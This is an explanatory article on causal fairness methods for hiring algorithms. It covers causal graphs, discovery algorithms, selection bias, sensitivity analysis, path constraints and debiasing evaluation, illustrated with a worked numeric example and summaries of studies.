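One wrong arrow can substantially change the answer. If an analyst reversed the arrow from Gender to Major, the major would count as a confounder. The analyst would then compare only men and women with the same major, and the estimated total effect of gender would fall from 22 points to 10. Timing rules out that mistake, because people have a sex before they choose a degree. But timing doesn't always settle an arrow's direction. For example, the arrow between skills and career gaps could point either way, because poor skills can lead to a gap and a long gap can erode skills.

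Overlap matters because the calculation uses the hiring rate for each combination of gender and major. If only 4 of the 500 women had studied computer science, one more job offer would raise the hiring rate for female computer scientists by 25 percentage points. An analyst estimating how the 300 male computer scientists would fare if the employer treated them as women would have to rely on that rate.

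### A cause missing from the records

A missing common cause is harder to notice. Suppose half the men and half the women have a talent for programming. Recruiters can see this talent in the projects on a résumé, but the employer's database doesn't record it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Talented applicants who studied computer science | 100 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| Other applicants who studied computer science | 0 of 250 | 75 of 250 |
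| Talented share of computer scientists | 100% | 75% |
| Talented share of those with other degrees | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The totals are the same as before, with 100 women and 300 men in computer science. But women are now more often talented than men with the same kind of degree, by 25 percentage points. Suppose the employer decides like this, with Talent equal to 1 for talented applicants and 0 for the rest:

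hiring chance = 0.025 + 0.175 × Major + 0.15 × Gender + 0.2 × Talent

This equation reproduces all four hiring rates in the original table. The employer's preference for men is now 15 points instead of 10, and the indirect effect is 7 points instead of 12. The records look the same because women's greater talent offsets 5 points of the preference. No test on data about gender, major and hiring can distinguish this employer from the original one. An analyst who fitted the original graph and cut the arrow from Gender to Hired would remove only 10 of the 15 points.

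### Why several graphs fit the same data

Even complete records may not determine the arrows. The second employer in the worked example ignores gender, so men and women with the same degree have the same chance of being hired. Three graphs predict that pattern:

Gender → Major → Hired

Gender ← Major ← Hired

Gender ← Major → Hired

With suitable probabilities, each of these graphs can reproduce the records exactly. Researchers call such graphs Markov equivalent. The data can rule out the graph Gender → Major ← Hired, however, because that graph implies that gender and hiring are unrelated overall but related among people with the same major.

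The PC algorithm, which D-BIAS uses to draft its graph, relies on this difference. In the second employer's records, it finds that gender and hiring are unrelated among people with the same major, so it deletes the line between them and keeps the other two. If gender and hiring had been unrelated without holding the major fixed, the algorithm would have pointed both remaining lines at the major. Here it leaves them without arrowheads, and someone who knows what came first has to add the directions. For the first employer, the algorithm can't delete any line, so it returns a triangle with no arrowheads.

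More data doesn't always settle which way the arrows in a causal graph point. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) generated 100,000 records from a known graph with six variables and seven arrows. The algorithms PC, FCI and GES each recovered four arrows correctly and left three lines undirected, as they would with any number of records.

An algorithm called LiNGAM can find the direction of every line in the graph by making stronger assumptions. In a supplement, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues explain that it predicts one variable from another and checks whether the prediction errors are independent of the supposed cause. If effects are linear and the random influences aren't normally distributed, the errors are independent only when the supposed cause is the real one. LiNGAM recovered the whole graph when the random influences were uniformly distributed,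 but got it wrong when they were normally distributed. The researchers couldn't apply it to their real data, which mixed numbers with categories, as hiring records usually do.

### False links and missing links

Causal discovery, the search for a graph in data, also makes errors about which variables are linked. Ghai and Mueller could check for these errors because they used synthetic hiring data, in which the true links were known. The PC algorithm found many of them, but it also linked SAT scores to college grades, although neither affected the other. Both presumably depended on scholastic aptitude, which was missing from the data. PC assumes that the data include every common cause, so it linked the two directly when no recorded variable could explain their correlation.

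The mistake did little harm in this case because neither score lay on a path from gender to the job. If gender had affected SAT scores, however, the false link could have created a false path through grades.

In records of criminal defendants, the PC algorithm drew an arrow between age and race because the white defendants were older on average than the Black ones. Ghai and Mueller attributed the arrow to how the sample arose and deleted it. They were right that neither variable causes the other, but the age difference remains in the data and can still contribute to a racial gap. The standard fairness model handles this better because it can treat age as a confounder.

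PC can also miss a real link. In the worked example, a chi-squared test of whether hiring depends on gender among people with the same major gives a p-value of 0.0007, so PC keeps the line between gender and hiring. With 500 applicants in the same proportions, the p-value is 0.026. At the threshold of 0.01 that Ghai and Mueller used in their demonstrations, PC would delete the line, and the graph would show no direct preference for men. At the 0.05 or 0.10 they suggest for smaller data sets, PC would keep the line. The finding of direct discrimination would therefore depend on the chosen threshold.

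### How much the fairness verdict changes

Most studies of this problem use data from outside hiring. Binkytė and colleagues ran four algorithms on records of criminal defendants and on US census data, then calculated the effects of race on reoffending and of sex on income. When an algorithm left a line in the graph without a direction, they tried both. Positive numbers in the table mean a disadvantage for non-white defendants or for women.

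| Effect | What differed between the graphs | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race on reoffending, total | Algorithm and arrow directions | 5.0 points | 12.5 points |
| Race on reoffending, through age and sex | Direction of the arrow between race and age | −6.4 | 9.6 |
| Sex on income, total | Direction of the arrow between sex and age | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| Sex on income, through age and marital status | Direction of the arrow between sex and age | −0.3 | 18.4 |

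The table somewhat overstates the difficulty. Race and sex don't affect a person's age, so a careful analyst would treat age as a confounder, which gives the lower figure in each of the last three rows.

Common sense isn't enough to decide whether a direct arrow exists, and the four algorithms disagreed. Two found a direct arrow from race to reoffending, and only one found a direct arrow from sex to income in the census data. Two studies described earlier estimated the direct effect of sex in US census data at 2.5 points and about 16 points. The graph is only part of the reason for this difference, because the studies also used different variables and methods.

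*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared four algorithms on records of 299 heart-failure patients. LiNGAM did best, finding 10 of the 27 links in the benchmark graph and adding 3 that weren't in it, while PC found 7 and added 4. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% with the benchmark graph and +3.2% with FCI's graph. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign means little. The benchmark came from one expert and the medical literature, and it contained loops, which these algorithms don't allow. The study provides stronger evidence that 299 records are too few than that any one algorithm is best.

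#### Graphs proposed by a language model

A language model can propose the arrows in a causal graph using only the variables' names and no data. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, the heart-failure researchers, tested this in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) by asking GPT-4o mini for a graph of 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease. In the reference graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume.

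They tried three ways of asking, five times each, and estimated the effect of sex from 100 simulated patient records. In 12 of the 15 runs, the conclusion about sex was wrong. One method, which drafts several complete graphs and merges them, produced the most accurate graphs overall but reached the wrong conclusion about sex all five times. In four of those runs, sex had no outgoing arrows, so its estimated effect was exactly zero. The graph had 19 arrows, and omitting the arrow from sex to brain volume barely changed its accuracy score but removed the entire effect.

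In three runs, the model itself deleted the arrows from sex when the researchers asked it to remove weakly justified ones. The same could happen with Gender → Hired, since a model asked for a plausible hiring process might leave out prejudice. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and current models may do better, but an auditor should still check the arrows from sex and race individually instead of relying on an overall accuracy score.

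### Who applies

Hiring records include only people who applied. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women could apply for a programming job, and half of each group are strong programmers. Strong programmers apply more often than others, and women apply less often than men:

| | Strong programmers who apply | Others who apply | Strong share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 60% |
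| Women | 200 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 80% |

Gender and ability are unrelated among the 2,000 people, but because of selection bias, the women among the 750 applicants are better programmers on average than the men. An analyst who saw only the applicants might draw an arrow from gender to ability.

Now suppose the employer hires 50% of the strong male programmers and 20% of the other men, and hires women of the same ability at rates 6 points lower. Overall, it hires 38% of both men and women, so the parity gap is zero. If the records include ability, a path analysis correctly finds the 6-point preference for men, but it also finds a 6-point indirect effect in women's favour. That indirect effect comes from who applied, not from any effect of sex on ability.

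An employer's own history can cause selection bias. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe a company that "women candidates know not to apply to". Such a company can look fair when an auditor compares its hires with its applicants. They suggest that auditors consider a wider group, such as everyone who applies for similar jobs. They found selection bias in 85% of the 14 standard fairness data sets they reviewed.

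The problem also affects methods that don't use a causal graph. Fawkes and colleagues calculated how far common fairness measures could be off if the data had realistic flaws. For many measures, the possible range was too wide to be useful. Demographic parity, which doesn't use recorded outcomes, was the most robust.

#### What selection does to counterfactual fairness

Selection is a bigger problem for claims about what would have happened to a particular person. The model in the law-school study by Kusner and colleagues implies that the male applicants, if born female, would have looked like the women who actually applied. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, object that some of those men might never have taken the entrance exam or gone to college if they had been women.

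They give a similar example involving disability. Someone who can study for only half as many hours as other students but still earns good enough grades to apply is probably exceptional. The usual model would treat that person as an average applicant without the disability, and so fail to correct for the disadvantage.

Fawkes and colleagues proved that selection is harmless only when the ratio of women's to men's application rates is the same at every level of ability. Women can still apply less often than men. In the example above, if 30% of the strong female programmers and 20% of the other women applied, 60% of the female applicants would be strong, the same as for men.

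Sometimes the data can show that this condition fails. A widely used set of US census records contains about half as many women as men. If selection had reduced the number of women evenly, no type of woman could have had more than about a 48% chance of being included. But the data set includes every woman in the census who met certain rules, such as working more than zero hours, so some types of woman had a 100% chance. No model of the usual kind can give correct counterfactuals for these data, which researchers have used to test many of the methods described earlier.

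If the condition fails, a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to the usual model still satisfies demographic parity among the people in the data, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that it achieves nothing more. In that case, the analyst could have used a simpler method that doesn't need a causal graph.

### Reporting a range instead of one number

If several graphs fit the data, an analyst can calculate the effect for each and report the range. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for all the equivalent graphs that agree with what experts know. Valério (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, also repeats the graph search on random resamples of the data, which shows whether a link appears only in some of them. For the defendants in Binkytė and colleagues' study, the indirect effect of race through age and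 sex would span at least −6.4 to 9.6 points. Because that range includes both negative and positive values, it doesn't show which group is at a disadvantage, but reporting it is more honest than reporting either number alone.

Other methods train a fair model without choosing one graph. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the analyst name features that may justify a difference, such as strength in construction work. The safest model uses only those features and ones that the protected attribute definitely doesn't affect. This discards a lot of information, so the paper's method uses all the features and penalizes any remaining unfair effect. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) groups the variables into clusters and searches only for arrows between clusters, which leaves fewer arrows to get wrong.

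Zuo and colleagues assume the data have no hidden common causes or selection bias, and Valério assumes there are no hidden variables. Their methods help with undirected lines, but because of these assumptions they would miss the hidden talent variable in the worked example.

#### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis deals with hidden causes by assuming that one exists and varying its strength. In the worked example, the share of talented people was 25 percentage points higher among women than among men with the same degree. If the employer adds 10 points to the hiring chance of talented applicants, its preference for men is 12.5 points, and if it adds 20, the preference is 15 points.

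A hidden cause could also make the preference look larger than it is. Talent could account for all of the recorded 10 points if, for example, it were 25 percentage points more common among men than among women with the same degree, and the employer added 40 points for it. People who know the job can judge whether that is plausible.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) automate this kind of check in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. They train a predictor that is counterfactually fair if the graph has no hidden causes. They then suppose that hidden causes make the unexplained parts of the features correlate, up to a chosen limit, recalculate each person's features for a different race, and measure how much the prediction changes.

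The method was tested on data about American law students and on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where the task was to predict employees' health. In both cases, hidden causes made the predictions less fair. Even the worst result was still better than those of two ordinary models, one that used race as an input and one that did not.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary models' unfairness by how far their predictions were from those of the counterfactually fair predictor, whose own fairness is in doubt.

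*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) calculates upper and lower bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The analyst sets a limit on how strong the hidden confounding could be, and a higher limit gives wider bounds. The method covers hidden causes that the protected attribute shares with a mediator, the outcome or another recorded variable. It doesn't cover a cause shared by the mediator and the outcome, such as the talent that affected both the choice of degree and the hiring decision.

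We can sometimes measure the strength by experiment instead of assuming it. Suppose we send both employers fictitious applications that list the same projects, with randomly assigned names and degrees. If the employers judge these as they judge real applications, the original employer would favour men's names by 10 points and computer science degrees by 30. The employer that also rewards talent would favour men's names by 15 points and computer science degrees by 17.5, although both employers have identical records.

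## Does editing the model do better than reweighting or constraints?

An employer that knows which paths it considers unfair, and has a causal graph it can defend, still has to choose a method. The three main approaches differ in what they need and what they deliver:

| Approach | What it changes | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Can it keep a permitted path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | How much each training record counts | Groups ought to have equal hiring rates | Equal weighted rates in the training data | No |
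| Constraints on group outcomes | The training procedure or the final decisions | The chosen measure, such as the parity gap, is the right one | A gap near the chosen limit, if new applicants resemble the old ones | Only by comparing applicants who are alike on the permitted features |
| Editing the causal model | One or more equations, and the records they generate | The graph is right and omits no important common cause | No effect along the cut paths in the new records | Yes |

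The next table shows the scores a model without the gender column would give after each treatment of the first employer's records in the worked example.

| Treatment | Computer science | Other subjects | Premium for the degree | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 13.3% | 34 points | 14 points |
| Reweighing | 43% | 16% | 27 points | 11 points |
| Constraint to a zero gap | 27% | 27% | 0 | 0 |
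| Cutting Gender → Hired | 45% | 15% | 30 points | 12 points |

Cutting the arrow leaves the largest gap of the three corrections. But in the employer's records, a computer science degree adds 30 points once we set aside the employer's preference for men, and only the edited model keeps that advantage. Editing therefore does best if the degree is a fair reason to prefer someone. If it isn't, the constraint brings the gap to zero without a causal graph, and cutting Major → Hired as well would only reproduce the constraint's scores.

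### Constraints on a path

Causal and constraint-based methods overlap, because an analyst can also put the limit on a path. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the example of a construction firm that hires by a strength test. Gender affects the test result and also the number of children an applicant has. They consider the path through the test fair, but not the direct path or a penalty for having children. Their method fits a model to the records under a limit on the unfair effect:

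maximise L(α), subject to ε₁ ≤ unfair effect ≤ ε₂

L(α) is the likelihood, which measures how well a model with parameters α fits the records. The analyst will tolerate effects between ε₁ and ε₂. The result describes a "fair world" that is as close as possible to the real one.

New applicants still come from the real world, so a model that is fair in the fair world may not treat them fairly. (*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) discusses the same difficulty.) Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore an applicant's actual value for any feature whose equation the constraint may have changed, and average over the values it could take in the fair world. This can discard a lot of information. In the worked example, one version of the method would average over majors and give every woman the same score, whatever her major.

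Nabi and Shpitser criticise Zhang, Wu and Wu's method because it corrects the training data but not new cases, so it offers no guarantee for those cases. It does lack that guarantee, although only small unfair effects remained in the predictions when Zhang and colleagues tested it. Nabi and Shpitser also object to removing extra arrows when the data can't separate a fair path from an unfair one, and they call this "redefining success".

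They tested their method on COMPAS, a set of records of criminal defendants in Florida named after a risk-scoring program. Without a constraint, the direct effect of race multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3 for Black defendants compared with white ones. Limiting that factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out reduced it to 64.0%. In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, Nabi and Benkeser (2024) later derived exact formulas for adjusting the unconstrained predictor to get the most accurate one under such limits.

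Blocking one causal path can distort a model's estimate of another. In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) simulated an outcome that depended on a protected attribute with a weight of −1 and on two legitimate features with weights of 1. When they forced the attribute's weight to zero, the other two fell to about 0.5, because the features were correlated with the attribute and absorbed part of its effect. The same effect raises the degree's premium from 30 points to 34 when we delete the gender column.

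Their method, which they designed for continuous attributes such as age, adds a penalty for changing the influence of permitted features:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × forbidden effects + λ₂ × change in permitted effects

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the priority of each aim. In the worked example, the same idea gives computer scientists 45% and everyone else 15%, just as cutting the arrow does.

Edström and colleagues proved that a predictor can fully meet both aims only if the permitted feature has the same influence for every protected group. The first employer meets this condition because the degree adds 30 points for both men and women. If it added 40 points for men and 20 for women, no gender-blind score could match both increases, and the analyst would have to compromise. On COMPAS, a version that weighted both aims equally preserved the influence of prior offences and charge severity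 much better than the alternatives. It had similar accuracy but left slightly more of the direct effects of race, sex and age.

### A test on nine generators

Van Breugel and colleagues suggested that DECAF's cuts would work in other programs that generate synthetic data. In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) tested the cuts in nine generators of three types, over 2,520 runs on US census records and COMPAS. After each run, they trained a model on the synthetic data and measured its parity gap on real records.

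The cuts reduced the gap in all three types of generator. Golob and colleagues measured the resulting loss in predictive performance with AUC, the ranking score also used in DECAF's own census test. Cutting only the paths that bypassed permitted features lowered AUC by about 0.07 on average, and cutting every path lowered it by about 0.15. On the census data, cutting every path left two of the three types with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.54, about as good as guessing (0.5).

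They also compared the cuts with standard corrections, using one generator, MST. It adds noise to protect privacy, and a "privacy budget" limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. The table gives the parity gaps at a budget of 10.

| Treatment | Census | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 points | 19.0 points |
| Reweighing | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Constrained training (exponentiated gradient) | 5.8 | 5.3 |
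| Equalised-odds post-processing | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Cutting the direct link | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Cutting all but permitted paths | 2.9 | 15.5 |
| Cutting every path | 0.6 | 14.8 |

Cutting every path did best on the census data but much worse than the standard corrections on COMPAS. The COMPAS ranking reversed at a stricter budget of 1, where cutting every path left a gap of 6.7 points, compared with 13.2 for reweighing and 11.5 for constrained training. However, accuracy there was within about a point of what a model achieves by giving everyone the more common answer. Such a model would have no gap, so a small gap here may only mean that the model had learned very little.

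The comparison is also a poor test of causal editing because MST doesn't use a causal graph. It builds a network of associations between columns, with no arrows, and Golob and colleagues blocked links in that network. In their census runs, none of the networks they examined linked a protected attribute directly to income, so there was no direct link to cut. If that was also true in this comparison, the drop from 7.3 to 6.2 points is noise.

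Neither data set is about hiring, and the parity gap includes differences that arise through fair paths. By this measure, the 12-point gap that remains in the worked example after cutting Gender → Hired would count as a failure, even if you consider the degree a fair criterion.

Golob and colleagues argue that the main advantage of correcting the generator is practical, because anyone who trains a model on the released data can't leave the correction out. That would matter to a job platform that supplied training data to many employers. An employer that trains its own model would gain little, since it already controls every stage.

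### What each path costs in accuracy

An employer can ask how much accuracy it would lose by removing each path separately. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) calls this the path-specific excess loss, which is the increase in a predictor's error when the analyst removes one more effect and keeps the others at their original size.

In the worked example, we measure error as the average squared difference between the score and the recorded decision (1 for hired, 0 for rejected). We remove the direct effect first, then the indirect one.

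| Scores | Error | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Using gender and degree | 0.1670 | 22 points |
| Direct effect removed (45% and 15%) | 0.1695 | 12 points |
| Both effects removed (27% for everyone) | 0.1971 | 0 |

Removing the direct effect closes 10 points of the gap and adds 0.0025 to the error. Removing the indirect effect closes the other 12 points and adds 0.0276, about 11 times as much. These figures only show that the degree predicts the employer's past decisions, although an employer could use them to argue that the degree is a business necessity.

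The error added by removing a path can depend on which paths the analyst has already removed. An analyst can remove direct, indirect and spurious effects in six different orders, so Plečko and Bareinboim average over all six. For each path, they then divide the reduction in the gap by the added error to measure how much fairness improves per unit of error.

In US census data on the salaries of government employees, removing the indirect effect of sex reduced accuracy the most, and removing the direct effect gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In COMPAS, removing the indirect effect of race lowered AUC by about 12% and narrowed the racial gap by 5 points. Removing the spurious effect lowered AUC by 6% and narrowed the gap by 3 points. The direct effect contributed almost nothing to the predictions.

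Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict. They note that studies which found no conflict often tested equalised odds. A model that perfectly copies a prejudiced employer's decisions satisfies equalised odds, so those studies are weak evidence that a hiring algorithm can be both fair and accurate.

### Do causal rules make everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, object to the policies that causal rules produce. They imagine a college whose staff all want students to graduate. The staff differ in how much they value admitting more students from an under-represented race, but none oppose it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every possible population of applicants, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness, a path-specific rule or a causal version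 of equalised odds is "strongly Pareto dominated". This means that there is another policy, which the college has room for, that every member of staff would prefer.

In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, counterfactual fairness forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test score. The worked example has the same problem if we require each applicant's chance of being hired to equal the average chance they would have had as the other gender:

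1. Every female computer scientist would also have studied the subject as a man, so she must have the same chance as a male computer scientist.
2. Of the male computer scientists, one-third would have studied the subject as women and two-thirds would not. A man's chance must therefore be one-third of a female computer scientist's chance plus two-thirds of another woman's. Since the female computer scientist's chance equals his own, the other woman's must too.
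3. Every man with another degree would also have had another degree as a woman, so he must have the same chance as those women.

All 1,000 applicants must therefore have a 27% chance of being hired, so the employer would hire about 108 computer scientists and 135 women. If it instead hired 100 women and 130 men with computer science degrees, plus 40 other women, it would have 230 computer scientists and 140 women, which is more of both.

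The scores we calculated earlier with Kusner and colleagues' method avoid the lottery because they fail this strict test. The method applies the rule to an applicant's hidden inclination, which the employer can only estimate. A female computer scientist scores 45%, but the same person would score 35% as a man.

Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge an exception. If race lowered the test score of every applicant in a group by the same amount, the college could satisfy the rule by lowering that group's cut-off to match. They think such uniform effects are rare. They add that if the college also considered age, and race had no effect on age, the rule would make it admit people by age alone.

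The theorem leaves out anyone who cares about how the employer treats individuals. Suppose the employer in the worked example fills its 270 places at random from the computer scientists. On average, 67.5 of the places go to women. If it instead took all 100 female computer scientists and filled the other 170 places with male computer scientists, it would have more women and no fewer computer scientists. Someone who values only the total numbers of women and computer scientists would prefer this, but someone who thinks that a man and a woman with the same degree deserve the same chance would not.

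The policies that Nilforoshan and colleagues favour generally use a separate cut-off for each group, which US law forbids for employment tests. Their proof also covers the non-causal version of equalised odds, so it is no reason to prefer that constraint to a causal method. They recommend choosing the policy with the best expected consequences, including diversity, and accept that estimating those consequences and agreeing on their value would be hard.

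### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two rules are equivalent. If they were, an employer that wanted counterfactual fairness could equalise the distribution of scores across groups and skip the causal model. A counterfactually fair predictor relies on hidden traits, such as a law student's knowledge. If those traits are independent of sex and race, the predictions have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its score as the hidden trait. Changing a person's sex then leaves the trait, and so the prediction, unchanged.

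A simple method, tested on the law-school data, takes each student's rank within their own group and gives them the score at the same rank in the whole population. Its prediction error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Kusner and colleagues' method of estimating hidden knowledge and 0.881 for a model with no fairness rule. Another of Kusner and colleagues' methods had an error of 0.908, but its predictions failed the test for demographic parity.

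Silva (2024), who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that calling a score a hidden trait doesn't make it one. Rosenblatt and Witter say that their proof lets them choose the causal model, but a real applicant's counterfactual depends on how the world works.

Like fairadapt, matching ranks assumes that a woman whose test score beats 80% of women's would also have beaten 80% of men's if she had been a man. This is true if people's scores as women and as men are perfectly correlated. If the correlation were only 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed, her expected score as a man would beat about 66% of men's. No data can settle the correlation, so an employer that matches ranks is making an unstated causal assumption.

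Counterfactual fairness also implies demographic parity only under certain conditions. A counterfactually fair predictor can still use a confounder such as age, so the groups' average scores may differ. Kusner and colleagues noted that demographic parity may also fail when the records don't reveal the hidden trait exactly. In the worked example, their method gives men and women the same average score but different distributions, so filling the places from the top still favoured men.

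Silva adds that a fair prediction is only one input to a decision, so a college could combine it with a minimum intake from some group. This also weakens Nilforoshan and colleagues' objection, because they apply the causal rules to the decisions themselves. But for an employer, a minimum intake by sex or race would bring back the legal risks of separate cut-offs.

Rosenblatt and Witter's conclusion is most useful to an employer that wants to remove every effect of gender and whose applicant data has no confounders such as age. Matching ranks is then much simpler than fitting a causal model, and it relies on an assumption about individuals that many causal methods also need. But matching ranks can't replace a method that keeps a permitted causal path. In the worked example, an employer that accepts the path through the degree would leave a 12-point gap in scores, which matching ranks would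 remove.

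## How to tell whether debiasing worked

An employer that has corrected its training data still has four things to find out:

- whether the effect along the targeted path shrank
- whether the permitted paths survived
- whether a model trained on the new data treats real applicants differently
- whether that model still picks people who do the job well

The corrected records can show what happened to each causal path, but not how the model will treat real applicants, whose features nobody has edited. They also can't show how well the people it picks will work, because simulated hires have no job performance to measure.

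### What D-BIAS measures

After each edit, Ghai and Mueller's tool reports eight figures: five on fairness, two on how well a model predicts, and one on how far the new records differ from the old.

Two of the fairness figures, the parity gap and "individual bias", describe the records themselves. Individual bias is the average share of a record's nearest neighbours that have a different outcome. It is a weak measure of discrimination, because an employer that hired every computer scientist and nobody else would score zero, even if that meant hiring 60% of the men and 20% of the women. In the records of criminal defendants, individual bias fell from 33.9% to 2.2% after the correction, although the racial gap in outcomes fell by only a point. The simulation probably caused part of the drop in individual bias. D-BIAS gives each simulated record its most likely category, so similar people tend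 to get the same outcome whether or not the edit removed any bias.

The other three compare a trained model's errors for men and women. In the synthetic hiring test, the gap in missed hires fell from 14.3 points to 1.4, and the gap in wrongly predicted hires fell from 6.8 to 3.6. D-BIAS calculates these gaps by training the model on half of a data set and testing it on the other half, so the test applicants apparently have edited majors too, whereas real applicants have the degrees they earned.

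D-BIAS measures accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with the original hiring decisions, which still include the prejudice that the user has just removed.

### Accuracy against a prejudiced record

In the worked example, the employer hires an applicant if a random number V falls below that applicant's hiring chance. An employer with no preference for men could give every computer scientist a 45% chance and everyone else a 15% chance. It would reject 25 of the men the real employer hired and hire 25 of the women the real employer rejected.

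Fifty of the 1,000 recorded outcomes are therefore wrong, and these errors are the label bias. A model that perfectly reproduced the unprejudiced decisions would be 95% accurate against the records, while a perfect copy of the prejudiced employer would be 100% accurate. An employer that chose the model with the higher accuracy on these records would choose the prejudiced one, even though it would be only 95% accurate against the unprejudiced decisions and the other model would be 100% accurate.

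Nobody can see V in real life, so researchers often add a known bias to existing data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) relabelled some of a disadvantaged group's successes as failures. Relabelling just a fifth of those successes noticeably harmed the fairness of the trained models, and label bias did more harm than having few members of the group in the data.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, did something similar with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as correct, then added b points on average to each man's score and subtracted b from each woman's. They trained a model on the text of the applications, without a gender column. To measure its bias, they used a language model to rewrite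 each application as a man's and as a woman's, changing names, pronouns, titles and words such as "daughter", and compared the two predictions. In theory,

model's bias = bias without the added error + 2b × D

D is how much the rewriting changes the estimated probability, based on the text, that the applicant is a man. It was about 0.91, so the model should learn 91% of the added bias even without being given anyone's gender. The measured bias closely matched this prediction. At b = 2.5, almost no women remained in the top 20%.

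With no added error, the model favoured women by 0.67 points. Isley and colleagues suggest that the text representation missed something that matters for admission and is more common among women, so the model used signs of gender as a substitute. They offer the same explanation for Amazon's recruiting tool, which may have penalised the word "women's" because it lacked job-relevant information, not because past recruiters were prejudiced. An analyst could therefore remove all the label bias and still find that changing a name alters the score.

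The study's own remedy was to have experts define hundreds of criteria, use a language model to rate each application on them, and train only on those ratings. This reduced the disparities and improved the quality of the selected group. The study could measure quality because it had kept the original scores. An employer with biased records can't make this check.

### Checking the labels with a correspondence study

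*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data on real hiring discrimination. The data came from an earlier correspondence study, in which Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old and had comparable skills. Employers called back 19% of the youngest group and 14% of the two older groups combined. The experimenters had made the groups alike on average, so the rates should have been equal without discrimination. This gives debiasing a known target, which ordinary hiring records don't provide.

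Sariola and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the callbacks and had each one select the top 16%, which was the employers' overall rate. Their measure of fairness was the false-positive-rate disparity:

disparity = false-positive rate for younger applicants − false-positive rate for older applicants

The false-positive rate here is the share of applicants labeled "no callback" whom the classifier selects. A disparity above zero means that the classifier selects a larger share of the younger applicants with this label than of the older ones. But the labels come from employers' decisions, which are biased.

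In a made-up example, they correct 20 labels in each age group:

| Group and labels | Labelled "no callback" | Of these, selected by the classifier | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, original | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Older, original | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Younger, corrected | 120 | 45 | 0.375 |
| Older, corrected | 80 | 5 | 0.0625 |

Twenty younger applicants got callbacks they should not have had. The classifier selected 15 of them, who now count as false positives. Twenty older applicants should have had callbacks but did not get them. The classifier selected 15 of them, who no longer count as false positives. The disparity rises from 0.10 to 0.31, although the classifier's decisions haven't changed.

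The result depends heavily on which labels change. If the classifier had selected none of those 40 people, the corrected rates would be 30/120 and 20/80, both 0.25, so the disparity would disappear.

#### The relabelling algorithm

To choose the labels, Sariola and colleagues estimate how much each applicant's age affected the decision:

1. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from the résumé and the applicant's age group.
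2. Predict each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one. The difference is the estimated individual treatment effect of being younger.
3. Find the younger applicant with a callback whose estimated effect is largest, and change the label to "no callback". Change one rejected older applicant's label to "callback".
4. Repeat until both groups have the same callback rate.

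On the whole data set, this would take about 408 changes on each side, or 2% of the labels. Kamiran and Calders's relabelling method would make the same number of changes, but it picks people by how promising they look, not by how much their age seems to have mattered.

The published algorithm picks the rejected older applicant with the smallest estimated effect of age, the person whose age seems to have done the least harm. The stated aim is to correct the decisions that age influenced most, which would require picking the applicant with the largest effect. This may be a misprint, so anyone who reuses the method should check which was intended.

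#### The hidden disparity

The table shows the disparity for a random forest classifier. "Equalised" means the researchers randomly deleted rejected older applicants until both groups in the training data had the same callback rate.

| Training data | Labels used for testing | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.038 |
| Equalised | Original | −0.031 |
| Equalised | Corrected | 0.042 |
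| Corrected | Corrected | 0.017 |

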